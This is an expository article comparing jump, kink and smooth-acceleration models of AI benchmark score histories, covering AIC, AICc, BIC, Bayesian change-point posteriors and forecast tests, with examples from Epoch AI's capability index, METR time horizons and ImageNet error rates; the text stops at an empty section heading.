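# Jump, kink or smooth acceleration: comparing models of AI benchmark histories

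## The competing curves and the records they are fitted to

AI researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score successive systems. The best scores, plotted by date, form a history, and some histories change pace. In the ImageNet competition, a yearly contest for image-labelling programs, every team mislabelled at least 25% of the images in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled only 16.4%, according to *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, a case study by AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden progress in the history of technology.

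A later change of pace dates from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first "reasoning models", which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Since that September, the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

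A change in benchmark scores may be a jump, in which scores step up once and then go on rising at the old pace, or a kink, in which they start to climb faster at a particular date and stay faster. It may also be both. Alternatively, the scores may show smooth acceleration, following a curve that was already bending upward, with no special date. To choose among these descriptions, an analyst writes each one as an equation, fits it to the dated scores and compares the results.

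### How a record series is made

Analysts usually keep a system only if its score beats that of every system released before it, which excludes most systems. The remaining systems form the record series. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) labels them "SOTA on release" (SOTA means state of the art). For an error rate, where lower is better, analysts keep each new low.

This procedure discards most of the data. In an analysis of ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025, Epoch AI started with 149 models and ended with 17 record points. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had even fewer points for its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, covered six years with 12 frontier models.

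Single benchmarks usually have sparser records. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Only 51% had results from three or more dates, and only 654 had a record series with at least five entries over at least a year. Among the series long enough to sort by shape, the largest group grew steadily and the next largest flattened early. The smallest group, 241 of 1,079, stayed nearly flat and then rose in a burst. The question of jump or kink arises in this last group.

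The points also fall unevenly in time. GPT-4 set an ECI record on 14 March 2023, and 352 days passed before Claude 3 Opus beat it by a third of a point. In spring 2025, o3 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro after 16 days. The Decoder, a news site, counted 17 changes of leader since GPT-4 lost first place, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. A fit that gives each record equal weight therefore has many points in recent months and only one, GPT-4, for the whole of 2023. Because that point is early and isolated, an error in GPT-4's score changes the slope of a straight line fitted to the series more than an equal error in any other record would.

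To check whether this matters, Epoch AI also built daily versions of its series. One carries the best score forward each day until the next record, and another draws a straight line between records. The second keeps a cluster of releases from looking like faster progress just because there are more of them. Neither adds information, since a thousand daily values computed from seventeen scores still contain only seventeen measurements.

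Those measurements also have errors. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126.2 on the index, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. That interval is more than nine points wide, while GPT-4.5, released two years later, scored about eleven points higher than GPT-4.

### Least squares and residuals

Every candidate curve has a few adjustable numbers, called parameters. Once these are set, the curve gives a score for each date, and the residual is the difference between the actual score and the curve's score. Least squares chooses the parameter values that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. One residual of 4 adds as much to this sum as sixteen residuals of 1, so a single outlying record can tilt the whole curve. The standard deviation of the residuals measures the scatter, which is the typical distance of the points from the curve.

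The date of a break can be estimated from the data or fixed beforehand from outside knowledge, such as the release date of o1-preview. Epoch AI estimated the date of its ECI kink. It tried 5,000 candidate dates, fitted the best pair of connected lines for each, and kept the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

Analysts cannot choose between the curves on closeness of fit alone. A straight line is a kinked line with a slope change of zero, so the best kinked line always fits at least as well as the best straight line, even when the trend did not change. Analysts therefore penalise extra parameters, compute probabilities for possible break dates, or test the curves on later data.

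### Eight curves

In the equations below, y is the score and t is the time in years since the first record. The letter a sets the level, b is a constant yearly gain, and T is the break date. The parameter counts leave out the scatter, which every fit also estimates.

The last column shows each curve applied to an invented record with three scores: 100 at the start, 112 at year 2 and 140 at year 4. The score rises 12 points in the first two years and 28 in the next two. Any break in a curve comes at year 2, immediately after the second score.

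| Curve | Score y at time t | Parameters | Score at year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | a + bt | 2 | 157 |
| Jump | a + bt before T; a + bt + d from T on | 3, or 4 with T free | 152 |
| Kink | a + bt before T; a + bt + c(t − T) from T on | 3, or 4 with T free | 168 |
| Jump plus kink | a + bt before T; a + bt + d + c(t − T) from T on | 4, or 5 with T free | 160 |
| Parabola | a + bt + qt² | 3 | 184 |
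| Exponential | a + k·e^(rt) | 3 | 205 |
| Hyperbola | a + k/(S − t) | 3 | 280 |
| Logistic (S-curve) | a + L/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | 4, or 3 with a fixed | 152 |

All of these curves except the line pass exactly through the three invented scores. The jump plus kink and the logistic each have more parameters than there are points, so many versions of each would fit exactly. The table shows one of each.

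The line forecasts a gain of 2b over the next two years, whatever the recent pace. In the invented record, its best-fitting slope is 10 points a year, and the line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. That pattern of residuals is the usual first sign that a history bends upward.

In the jump model, the score rises once by d and then continues to climb at the old rate b. Of the 28 points gained between year 2 and year 4, 16 came from the step and 12 from growth at rate b. The next two years therefore add only 12 points, because the step does not repeat.

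In the kink model, two straight lines meet at the break without a step. The added term c(t − T) is zero at the break and grows from there, and c is the extra gain per year. The invented score rose by 6 points a year before the break and by 14 after it, so the forecast is a further gain of 28 points every two years.

A jump plus kink consists of two unconnected lines, each with its own level and slope. Epoch AI fitted a similar curve, with one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Because it grouped models by kind and not strictly by date, the lines overlap. The older line runs until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, five months after the newer one begins. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the jump is the gap of about 4.7 points between the lines on the day of o1-mini's release, and the kink is the change in slope from roughly 6 to 14 points a year. For the invented record, a jump of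 8 points and a rise in slope from 6 to 10 points a year give a two-year forecast of 20 points.

The parabola, the exponential and the hyperbola all accelerate smoothly when q, k and r are above zero, but their slopes rise at different rates. In a parabola, each year's gain exceeds the last by the same amount, 2q. The invented score gains 4 points in its first year, then 8, 12 and 16, so the next two years should bring 20 and 24. In an exponential, gains over equal periods grow by a constant factor. The rate r sets that factor, and k sets the size of the growing part. If the invented score's two-year gains of 12 and 28 points were exponential, the next two years would bring a gain of about 65.

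The hyperbola accelerates faster still and reaches infinity at the finite date S. For the invented record, S is year 7, one year after the forecast of 280. An infinite value rules the curve out for percentage scores but is less absurd for time horizons. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do every task a human expert can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If such a system ever arrives, the trend leading to it must grow faster than any exponential.

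The logistic starts near a floor a, speeds up until its midpoint m, then slows toward a ceiling at a + L, and r sets its steepness. If the floor is known, three parameters remain to be fitted. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted METR's horizons this way in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, with a floor of zero. The logistic in the table has its midpoint at year 3 and its ceiling at 154. It gives the same score as the jump at year 6, but after that the jump keeps rising by 6 points a year while the logistic barely rises. The first part of a logistic looks very much like an exponential, and Kwa and colleagues judged it essentially impossible to predict a plateau from data that show no levelling off.

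Whether a score counts as a jump depends on the curve fitted to the earlier scores. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measured jumps in years of ordinary progress. Suppose the last score, five years ago, was 600 and progress had run at two units a year. The expected score now is 610, so a new score of 650 is 40 units above the trend, or twenty years ahead of schedule. When a trend was flat and then steeper, the researchers had to decide whether to call it exponential (smooth acceleration) or two periods of linear growth (a kink) before they could measure any jump.

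The number of jumps found in a record can depend heavily on the choice of curve. AI Impacts (2015) examined the size of the Royal Navy's largest class of battleship between 1637 and 1876. Against linear or exponential trends, the tonnage series had eleven jumps worth between ten and a hundred years of progress, and the displacement series had six. Against a hyperbola, which bends steeply enough to fit those increases, neither series had a jump of more than ten years.

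The judgement can also change as data arrive. AI Impacts (2019) describes how several surprisingly fast years may lead an observer to see a new, faster growth mode, while a few slow years can make what seemed a steeper slope look like noise around a flatter one.

### Log and logit scales

None of the eight equations specifies the units of y, and the choice of units affects the curve's shape. This is clearest with time horizons. Kwa and colleagues measured horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, a ratio of about 3,300. On a linear axis, the early models all appear at zero. They also have little effect on a least-squares fit, because a one-minute error counts the same whether the true value is two seconds or two hours. The researchers therefore took the logarithm of the horizon before fitting. On a log scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so a residual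 measures the curve's proportional error.

A straight line on this scale is already exponential growth. If log y = a + bt, then y = e^(a + bt), and y doubles at regular intervals. METR's measure doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025. A horizon that starts at one minute gains one minute during the first doubling and 64 minutes during the seventh, but its slope on the log scale stays constant.

The other curves also mean different things on the two scales. A jump in the logarithm multiplies every later horizon by a constant. A kink shortens the doubling time at one date, and a parabola shortens it gradually. An exponential fitted to the logarithm is what Epoch AI calls double-exponential growth on the original scale. A claim that AI progress has accelerated is therefore incomplete without the scale. METR's horizons accelerated throughout 2019 to 2025 when plotted in minutes but mostly did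 not when plotted as logarithms, although each model's horizon is the same in both plots.

Percentages need a different treatment because they have a ceiling. Once a system answers 95% of questions correctly, later systems can gain at most five more points, so progress must slow on the raw scale however good they are. The usual remedy is the logit, the logarithm of the odds, defined as logit p = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. Going from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine, from 1 to 9, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies them by eleven, from 9 to 99. The second step is therefore slightly longer on the logit scale, although it covers nine points rather than forty. A logistic curve with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100% becomes a straight line on this scale. Near the ceiling, plotting the logarithm of the error rate has a similar effect, and a straight downward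 line means that errors fall by the same proportion every year.

Capability indices have a transformation of this kind built in. For a mathematics index made to accompany the ECI, Epoch AI assumed that the logit of a model's chance of answering a question correctly is a(θ − b), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimated all three from the table of right and wrong answers, then rescaled the ability scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. A hard benchmark can extend the record after models reach the top of an easy one, so the method yields longer histories than any single test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, reports that abilities estimated in this way rise linearly with time, although the method uses no dates.

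On a log plot of time horizons, a change of slope may come partly from the tasks and not from the models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI systems and compared this with how long the tasks take people. Difficulty rose with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold and look the same on the plot.

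### Why the shape matters for forecasts

A jump raises scores once without changing the later growth rate, a kink makes growth permanently faster, and under smooth acceleration the growth rate keeps rising. The gap between the forecasts starts small and grows. On Epoch AI's two ECI lines, the September 2024 jump added a constant 4.7 points, while the steeper slope had added nearly 16 points after two years.

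Kwa and colleagues worked through the same contrast for time horizons. They started from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and a doubling time of 218 days, which puts a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If the true starting horizon were half as long, a downward jump on the log scale, the date would be delayed by 0.6 years. A doubling time twice as long, which halves the slope, would delay it by 4.8 years. A one-time doubling of the horizon would bring the date forward by 0.6 years, and halving the doubling time would bring it forward by 2.4 years.

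Growth in 2024 and early 2025 looked faster than the long-run trend. Kwa and colleagues suggested that this might be because developers had begun to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. That training might have raised the growth rate permanently, or it might have given a one-time boost from the easiest gains, after which growth would slow again. They thought a lasting increase was more likely, but they had too few models to tell whether the apparent speed-up was more than noise.

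## Three ways to score the competing curves

The three kinds of score treat a curve's extra parameters differently. Information criteria add a penalty for each fitted parameter. Bayesian change-point analysis averages the fit over many possible break dates and sizes, which lowers the score of a curve that fits well at only a few of them. Forecast tests fit each curve to the earlier scores and measure how well it predicts the later ones.

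### Information criteria

For a least-squares fit to n scores, the common criteria start from n ln(RSS/n), where RSS is the sum of squared residuals. They then add a penalty that grows with K, the number of fitted parameters:

- AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2K
- AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)
- BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + K ln n

The lowest value is best. K counts the variance of the residuals as a parameter, as Burnham and Anderson (2004) stress in *Multimodel Inference*, so a straight line has K = 3 and a kink at a fixed date has K = 4. The formulas assume that the residuals are independent and normally distributed.

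Only the differences between the curves' AIC values are meaningful. Measuring every score in tenths of a point would add the same constant to each curve's AIC. But an analyst cannot compare the AIC of a curve fitted to time horizons in minutes with the AIC of one fitted to their logarithms, because the two sums of squares are in different units.

The difference between two curves' scores gives an evidence ratio, exp(difference/2), which is their relative likelihood after the penalty. A difference of 2 gives a ratio of 2.7, and a difference of 10 gives 148. By Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb, a curve within 2 of the best has substantial support, one that trails by 4 to 7 has considerably less, and one that trails by more than 10 has essentially none. Some analysts treat the ratios as odds that one curve is the better choice. Maier (2013), in *Information criteria for deciding between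 normal regression models*, notes that not all statisticians accept this interpretation.

Suppose a straight line fitted to ten invented scores has a residual sum of squares (RSS) of 90, and a line with a kink at a date chosen beforehand has an RSS of 40. If the analyst can also choose the date to fit the scores, the RSS falls to 36.

| Curve | K | RSS | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
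| Line | 3 | 90 | 28.0 | 32.0 | 28.9 |
| Kink, date fixed | 4 | 40 | 21.9 | 29.9 | 23.1 |
| Kink, date fitted | 5 | 36 | 22.8 | 37.8 | 24.3 |

The kink with a fitted date beats the line by an evidence ratio of 13 to 1 under AIC but loses to it by about 19 to 1 under AICc. The kink with a fixed date beats the line on all three criteria, though its evidence ratio drops from 21 to 1 under AIC to less than 3 to 1 under AICc.

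AIC and AICc differ because of how the penalty works. A fitted curve follows some of the noise in its own data, so its log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability the curve gives to the data) is too high. *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* (2025) derives an average excess of about K. AIC subtracts that excess and multiplies the result by −2, which makes the penalty 2K.

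AIC's penalty of 2K is accurate only for large samples. With few points, a flexible curve passes so close to them that RSS/n falls well below the true variance. For a curve with four fitted coefficients and ten scores, RSS/n averages only 60% of that variance. Because AIC uses the logarithm of RSS/n, this low value makes the fit look better than it is. AICc corrects for this with a larger penalty, which simplifies to 2Kn/(n − K − 1). At n = 10, the penalty is 10, 16, 25 and 40 for K = 3, 4, 5 and 6, compared with 6, 8, 10 and 12 under AIC. With a hundred scores, the two penalties are nearly equal.

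Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc unless there are more than about 40 data points per parameter, and a series of a dozen or so records always has fewer. Researchers in other fields also use AICc for short series. For instance, *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* used it to choose between a straight line and a power law on at most 50 points.

Maier adds two restrictions. The first is that AICc is correct only if the analyst estimates the variance from the residuals. If the measurement errors are known in advance, the right criterion is plain AIC in the form RSS/σ² + 2k, where σ² is the known variance and is not counted in k. Epoch AI publishes an interval for each ECI score, but it covers only measurement error. Models also differ from the trend because some releases are better than others, so the total scatter is unknown and AICc applies. The second restriction,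 which is harder to satisfy, is that one of the candidate curves must be exactly right. Otherwise, AICc may be off by an unknown amount.

AIC and BIC also measure different things. AIC estimates how much information is lost by using the fitted curve in place of the real process, given the amount of data available. In practice, it favours the curve that would best predict a fresh set of scores from the same period. BIC approximates the probability of each curve given the data, assuming all the curves were equally probable beforehand. As data accumulate, BIC settles on the simplest of the curves closest to the real process.

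Burnham and Anderson prefer AIC for most real data, where they expect many effects of gradually decreasing size. They grant that BIC does better when a few large effects account for nearly everything. BIC would therefore suit a benchmark history in which one innovation changed the slope, while AIC would suit a history of dozens of small improvements that added up. Analysts seldom know beforehand which kind of history a benchmark has had.

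Neither criterion suits the daily versions of a record series, because both treat every daily value as a new measurement. Suppose one curve's RSS is 20% larger than another's. The term n ln(RSS/n) then differs by 3.1 with 17 scores, but by 182 with a thousand daily values interpolated from those same scores.

### Why a break date is not an ordinary parameter

The table above counts a fitted break date as one parameter, like a slope. The standard BIC does the same, according to *fastcpd* (2024), a paper on a software package for finding breaks. The theory behind the penalties does not cover break dates.

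If the trend never changed, the slope change c in the kink equation is zero and every break date T gives the same straight line, so T has no true value to estimate. Piepho and Ogutu (2003), in *Inference for the break point in segmented regression*, give this as the reason standard likelihood theory does not apply.

Feder (1975) showed in *The Log Likelihood Ratio in Segmented Regression* that when the data have fewer segments than the fitted curve, the improvement in fit does not follow the chi-square distribution that ordinary tests rely on. Its distribution is more complicated and depends on how the observations are spaced, so no single table of thresholds would be exact for unevenly spaced AI records.

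Searching over many dates also makes a false break more likely. An analyst who tests one date at the 5% level will find a false break one time in twenty. Ten independent tests would produce at least one about 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

Econometricians deal with this by changing the threshold. Hansen (2012), in lecture slides titled *Structural Breaks*, contrasts the classic test at a known date with the modern one, which computes the statistic at every candidate date and uses the largest. According to lecture notes from MIT, the largest statistic needs a higher critical value than a test at a known date. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, found that the usual tests are also no longer guaranteed to be the most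 powerful available, and derived replacements.

These tests leave out candidate break dates near either end of the series, because one of the two segments would have too few points. The manual for Stata's *estat sbsingle* command cites a recommendation to trim 15% from each end. In a series of 17 records, that removes two or three scores at each end, so the test cannot place a break at the newest model.

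Even when the break is real, the date of a jump behaves differently from the date of a kink. *On Asymptotic Distribution Theory in Segmented Regression Problems* (Feder, 1975) showed that results close to the usual theory hold for broken lines when every break exists. A kink is the point where two fitted lines cross, so the error in its date is roughly the error in the vertical gap between the lines at the break, divided by the change in slope. If the slope rises from 6 to 14 points a year and the gap is off by 2 points, the crossing moves by 2/8 of a year, or three months. With a smaller change in slope, the same error would move it further.

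A jump is easier to date than a kink. Moving a jump's date past a single score changes that score's residual by the full height of the step, so the few points next to the break are enough to locate it. According to *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (Nakajima and Ninomiya, 2025), the error in a kink's date shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the error in a jump's date in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of scores. Four times as much data halves the error for a kink and quarters it for a jump.

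Nakajima and Ninomiya then derived the AIC penalty for estimating the date of each kind of change. It remains 2 for a kink but is 6 for a break in level, because the log-likelihood near such a break varies randomly as the date changes, and the analyst picks its highest point. This overstates the fit by 3 on average, compared with 1 for an ordinary parameter.

The curves can include both kinks and jumps, so the criterion can choose between them. A kink adds 4 to the penalty, for the new slope and its date. A jump plus kink adds 10, for the new level, the new slope and the date, so it is preferred only if it lowers n ln(RSS/n) by more than 6 relative to a kink alone. Applying this criterion to new COVID-19 infections in the United Kingdom suggested that some jumps reported in an earlier analysis might not exist.

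The correct penalty made a large difference in their simulations. In one set, each trial had 100 data points with a single jump halfway through, 1.2 times the size of the scatter. With a penalty of 2 for the date, AIC selected two or more breaks in about two-thirds of the trials. With a penalty of 6, it selected exactly one break in 47% of trials and none in 34%. BIC missed the break in 78% of trials.

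The derivation of the penalty of 2 for a kink assumes that the kink exists, so it gives no penalty for the situation Feder described, in which an analyst asks whether a record has any kink at all. In simulations with one true kink, AIC selected extra kinks in 8% to 17% of trials. The results are also for large samples, and even the smallest simulation had 100 points, several times as many as METR's or Epoch AI's record series.

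No penalty can separate curves that agree at every observed date. *Estimating and Testing Kinks in Panel Data Models* (2026) gives the example of a sudden step between two observations and a steep ramp that starts at one and ends at the next, which differ only where there are no data. For instance, a step on any day in the long gap after GPT-4's ECI record would fit the records equally well.

### Change-point posteriors

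A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible number of breaks and to each possible date. A simple prior assigns probability one half to no break and divides the other half evenly among the gaps between successive scores. If two breaks are possible, the prior also spreads some probability over all pairs of gaps. Seventeen scores have 16 gaps and 120 pairs of gaps, so each pair starts with a very small probability.

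The total probability for a single break can be spread evenly across gaps or across days. The 352 days after GPT-4 get one sixteenth of it if each gap is equally likely, and about a quarter if each day is.

The analyst also needs priors for the level, slope, scatter and size of the break. The marginal likelihood of a break date is the probability of the observed scores averaged over all these values, weighted by their priors:

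p(scores | T) = ∫ p(scores | T, parameters) × p(parameters) d(parameters)

Multiplying this by the prior probability of T, and dividing by the total over all dates and the no-break case, gives the change-point posterior.

Suppose there are nine candidate dates for a break. A break at one date makes the scores 60 times as probable as they would be with no break, a break at either neighbouring date makes them 30 times as probable, and a break at any of the other six makes no difference. The average over the nine dates is 14. If a break and no break start out equally likely, the posterior probability of a break is 14/15, or 93%. The probability of a break at the best date is 44%, and at each neighbour it is 22%. An analyst who looked only at the best date would put the evidence for a break at 60 to 1 rather than 14 to 1, so averaging corrects for the search over dates without a separate penalty.

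With one break and a few dozen scores, a computer can try every possible break date. Larger problems need sampling or a shortcut. *Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis of Changepoint Problems* (Carlin, Gelfand and Smith, 1992) applies the Gibbs sampler to changing regressions, among other problems. The sampler draws each unknown in turn from its distribution given the current values of the others. For a broken line, it draws a break date given the two lines, then new lines given the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws that fall on a date approximates that date's posterior probability.

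When the number of breaks is unknown, the possible combinations multiply quickly. Lian (2007), in *Bayes and empirical Bayes changepoint problems*, computed marginal probabilities with a recursion that avoids listing them all. Fearnhead (2006) analysed a broad class of models with several breaks. Lian also argued for drawing samples from the posterior instead of reporting the single most probable set of breaks, because samples retain the uncertainty about the dates. In the example with nine dates, reporting only the best date would leave out the 56% probability that it is wrong.

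The prior on the size of the break has a large and sometimes unwelcome effect. Suppose the scores suggest a jump of d = 8 points with a standard error of s = 3, and the prior for its size is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation w. The Bayes factor, which is the marginal likelihood with the jump divided by the marginal likelihood without it, is

√(s²/(s² + w²)) × exp[(d²/2s²) × w²/(w² + s²)]

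With a prior of width w = 8 points on the size of the jump, the Bayes factor is about 8 in favour of the jump. With the same scores, it is about 1 when w = 100 and about 0.1, or ten to one against the jump, when w = 1,000. A very wide prior puts most of its probability on jumps of hundreds of points, which the data rule out, so the likelihood averaged over the prior falls. An analyst who chooses a vague prior to be neutral therefore favours the simpler curve. Vague priors on the level and the scatter matter much less, because the curves with and without a break share those parameters and the effect largely cancels.

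BIC needs no explicit prior, but the break date is still a problem. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) describes a modified BIC, which Zhang and Siegmund derived in 2007 from the Bayes factor for a series that moves between constant levels. *tidychangepoint* (2024) gives the formula, in which the penalty for each break is 3 ln n, adjusted for the lengths of the segments. The ordinary BIC adds 2 ln n per break, for the new level and its date. *fastcpd* extends the modified version to other kinds of curve.

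A high posterior probability of a break also depends on which curves were compared. If the choices are a straight line and a kink, and the true history is a parabola, the kink will usually score higher, because two lines fit a bend better than one. The posterior for the break date may even concentrate on a few dates near the middle of the record. To test for smooth acceleration, the analyst also has to compute the marginal likelihood of a smooth curve. Burnham and Anderson make the related point that a posterior near 1 does not show that a model is true.

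### Leaving out one score at a time

Analysts can also test the curves on held-back data. The Bayesian version of this test is ELPD-LOO (expected log predictive density, estimated by leave-one-out cross-validation). The analyst removes one observation, fits the curve to the rest and records the logarithm of the probability density that the fit gives to the missing value. The analyst repeats this for every observation and adds up the logarithms. The curve with the highest total scores best.

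The score rewards realistic estimates of uncertainty as well as accurate predictions. Suppose a fit predicts 140 with a standard deviation of 3. If the missing score is 143, it contributes −2.5 to the total, and if it is 149, it contributes −6.5. A fit with the same prediction but a standard deviation of 6 would get −2.8 and −3.8, which is slightly worse when the prediction is close and much better when it is far off.

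Leave-one-out scores have much in common with AIC, which, as Burnham and Anderson note, has cross-validation properties when the observations are independent. Like AIC, they mainly test interpolation, because a benchmark score left out of the middle of a record has neighbours on both sides. At year 3, between the last two scores in the invented record from the first section, the kink gives 126, the parabola 124, the exponential 123 and the hyperbola 122.5. We could hardly tell these curves apart using a score with a scatter of 3 points, although their forecasts for year 6 ran from 168 to 280.

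Leaving out a random tenth or fifth of the scores has the same defect, since most of the missing points still lie between others and the fit can use models from 2025 to "predict" one from 2024. Leaving out single task results can be worse. If a model has a hundred other results, they already determine its ability well, so the prediction for the missing one depends very little on the shape of the long-run trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's task results, found four curves with similar ELPD-LOO scores and forecasts that differed by years.

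### Forecasting with an expanding window

A forecast test holds out only the scores after a cutoff date. The analyst fits every curve to the scores up to that date and compares the predictions with the later scores. The analyst then adds the next score to the fitting data and refits all the curves, repeating the process until no later scores remain.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI measured the error in each window as a root mean square. If a curve misses two later scores by 1 point and 3 points, the squares are 1 and 9, their mean is 5, and the error is about 2.2 points. Averaging these errors over the windows gives one number per curve, in the benchmark's units. The method doesn't explicitly penalize extra parameters, because a curve that fits noise in the training data tends to forecast badly.

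The analyst has to choose the first cutoff date. Epoch AI required at least four or five scores for each fit, which put the first cutoff in June 2024 for the ECI and in January 2024 for METR's time horizons. An earlier cutoff gives more windows, but some of them contain hardly more scores than the curve has parameters. A hyperbola fitted to four points may go to infinity a few months after the cutoff and produce an enormous error, which can dominate the average. A later cutoff gives more stable fits but leaves fewer forecasts to score.

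The starting date also affects curves with a break. Until the window includes scores from after the break, the kinked curve is a straight line and makes the same forecasts as the straight-line model. Windows that end before the break can still distinguish a straight line from a parabola, but they contain no evidence about the kink. Epoch AI used BIC to decide, within each window, whether its version of the kinked curve should include a break.

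An analyst also has to choose a horizon, which is how far ahead the forecasts run. Epoch AI computed errors for the next score alone and for all scores within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months of the cutoff. At short horizons all the curves predict nearly the same value, and the error is mostly scatter. At long horizons their predictions diverge, but fewer cutoffs have a full year of later data. Epoch AI chose six months as its main horizon before looking at the results. Choosing in advance prevents an analyst from picking whichever of the five horizons happens to favour a preferred curve.

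Because releases are unevenly spaced, Epoch AI calculated the errors both per release and per day, using interpolated scores for the days between releases.

The test provides less independent evidence than the number of windows suggests. Each training set adds only one score to the previous one, so successive fits are nearly the same. The test periods also overlap. If new records arrive monthly and the horizon is six months, one surprisingly strong model falls into the test periods of six cutoffs, and every curve that forecast slow growth is penalized six times for it. Epoch AI's ECI cutoffs began in June 2024 and its analysis appeared in April 2026, which leaves room for fewer than four non-overlapping six-month test periods.

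Ordinary standard errors would be too small because they treat the windows as independent trials. Epoch AI instead removed one score at a time, or a block of 10% of the days in the daily versions, and compared the errors again to see how easily the ranking changed. Any curve that overtook the winner in at least 5% of these checks joined the set of best-performing curves. With fewer than 20 scores, a single removal is more than 5% of the checks, so one influential model can put a curve in the set. Epoch AI describes the method as approximate and not a formal statistical test. It measures how much the ranking depends on individual models, but it cannot show whether a different two years would have produced a different winner.

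An expanding window also hides the later scores only from the fit, not from the analyst, who may add a curve to the list because it matches what happened. For example, Epoch AI uses separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, but reasoning models first appeared three months after the first ECI cutoff.

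## ImageNet error rates, 2010 to 2017

The ImageNet contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017, and each winner made fewer mistakes than any earlier one, so the record series has eight scores spaced a year apart. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then used them to label test photographs whose categories the organisers withheld. A program could offer five labels for each photograph. The top-5 error is the share of test photographs for which none of the five was right.

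The 2010 and 2011 winners trained classifiers on image features that people had designed, whereas AlexNet, the 2012 winner, learned its features directly from the pixels. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the network, which had eight layers and 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on two graphics processors. One such network had an error rate of 18.2% on the 2012 test, and the winning 16.4% came from averaging the predictions of five. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, AlexNet was the only one in 2012, and by 2014 nearly all entries were deep networks.

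### The winning scores and their test images

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), by the contest's organisers, gives the results up to 2014, and the ImageNet website lists the later ones. All errors below are for entries that used only the supplied training data. Log error is the natural logarithm of the error rate in percent.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error (%) | Fall in points | Fall in log error | Second-placed team (%) |
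|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2 | – | – | 33.6 |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8 | 2.4 | 0.09 | 31.0 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 | 9.4 | 0.45 | 26.2 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 | 4.7 | 0.34 | 13.0 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 | 5.0 | 0.56 | 7.3 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 | 3.1 | 0.63 | 3.58 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 3.03 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 2.48 |

The ImageNet test set stayed the same only from 2012, although the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes every team as scored on the same one. The organisers used 150,000 test images in 2010 and 100,000 in 2011, when they also changed 321 of the 1,000 categories. In 2012 they replaced another 90 categories with breeds of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues confirm that the test did not change from 2012 to 2014, and ImageNet (2016) announced that the classification data for that year were unchanged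 from 2012. For 2017, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives a total of 1,431,167 images, the same as in 2012.

The contest last changed its test images in 2012, the same year as AlexNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran AlexNet on the 2010 test images, where its error was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for the best method published in between. These three error rates, all on the same test, almost match the contest's winning rates for 2010 to 2012, so easier images cannot explain the fall in 2012.

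The 2012 test may have been slightly harder than the earlier ones. A single network like AlexNet had an error rate of 18.2% on the 2012 images and 17.0% on the 2010 images, a difference of 0.07 in log error. The error rate of XRCE, the 2011 winner, also rose, from 25.8% in 2011 to 27.1% in 2012. Neither comparison isolates the difficulty of the test, because the training images also changed and XRCE's two entries were not identical.

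The test set has 100,000 images, so sampling error hardly matters. Russakovsky and colleagues give a 99.9% confidence interval of 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet's error, or about ±0.02 in log error. The scores scatter around any simple trend by several times that amount.

### Percentage points or logarithms

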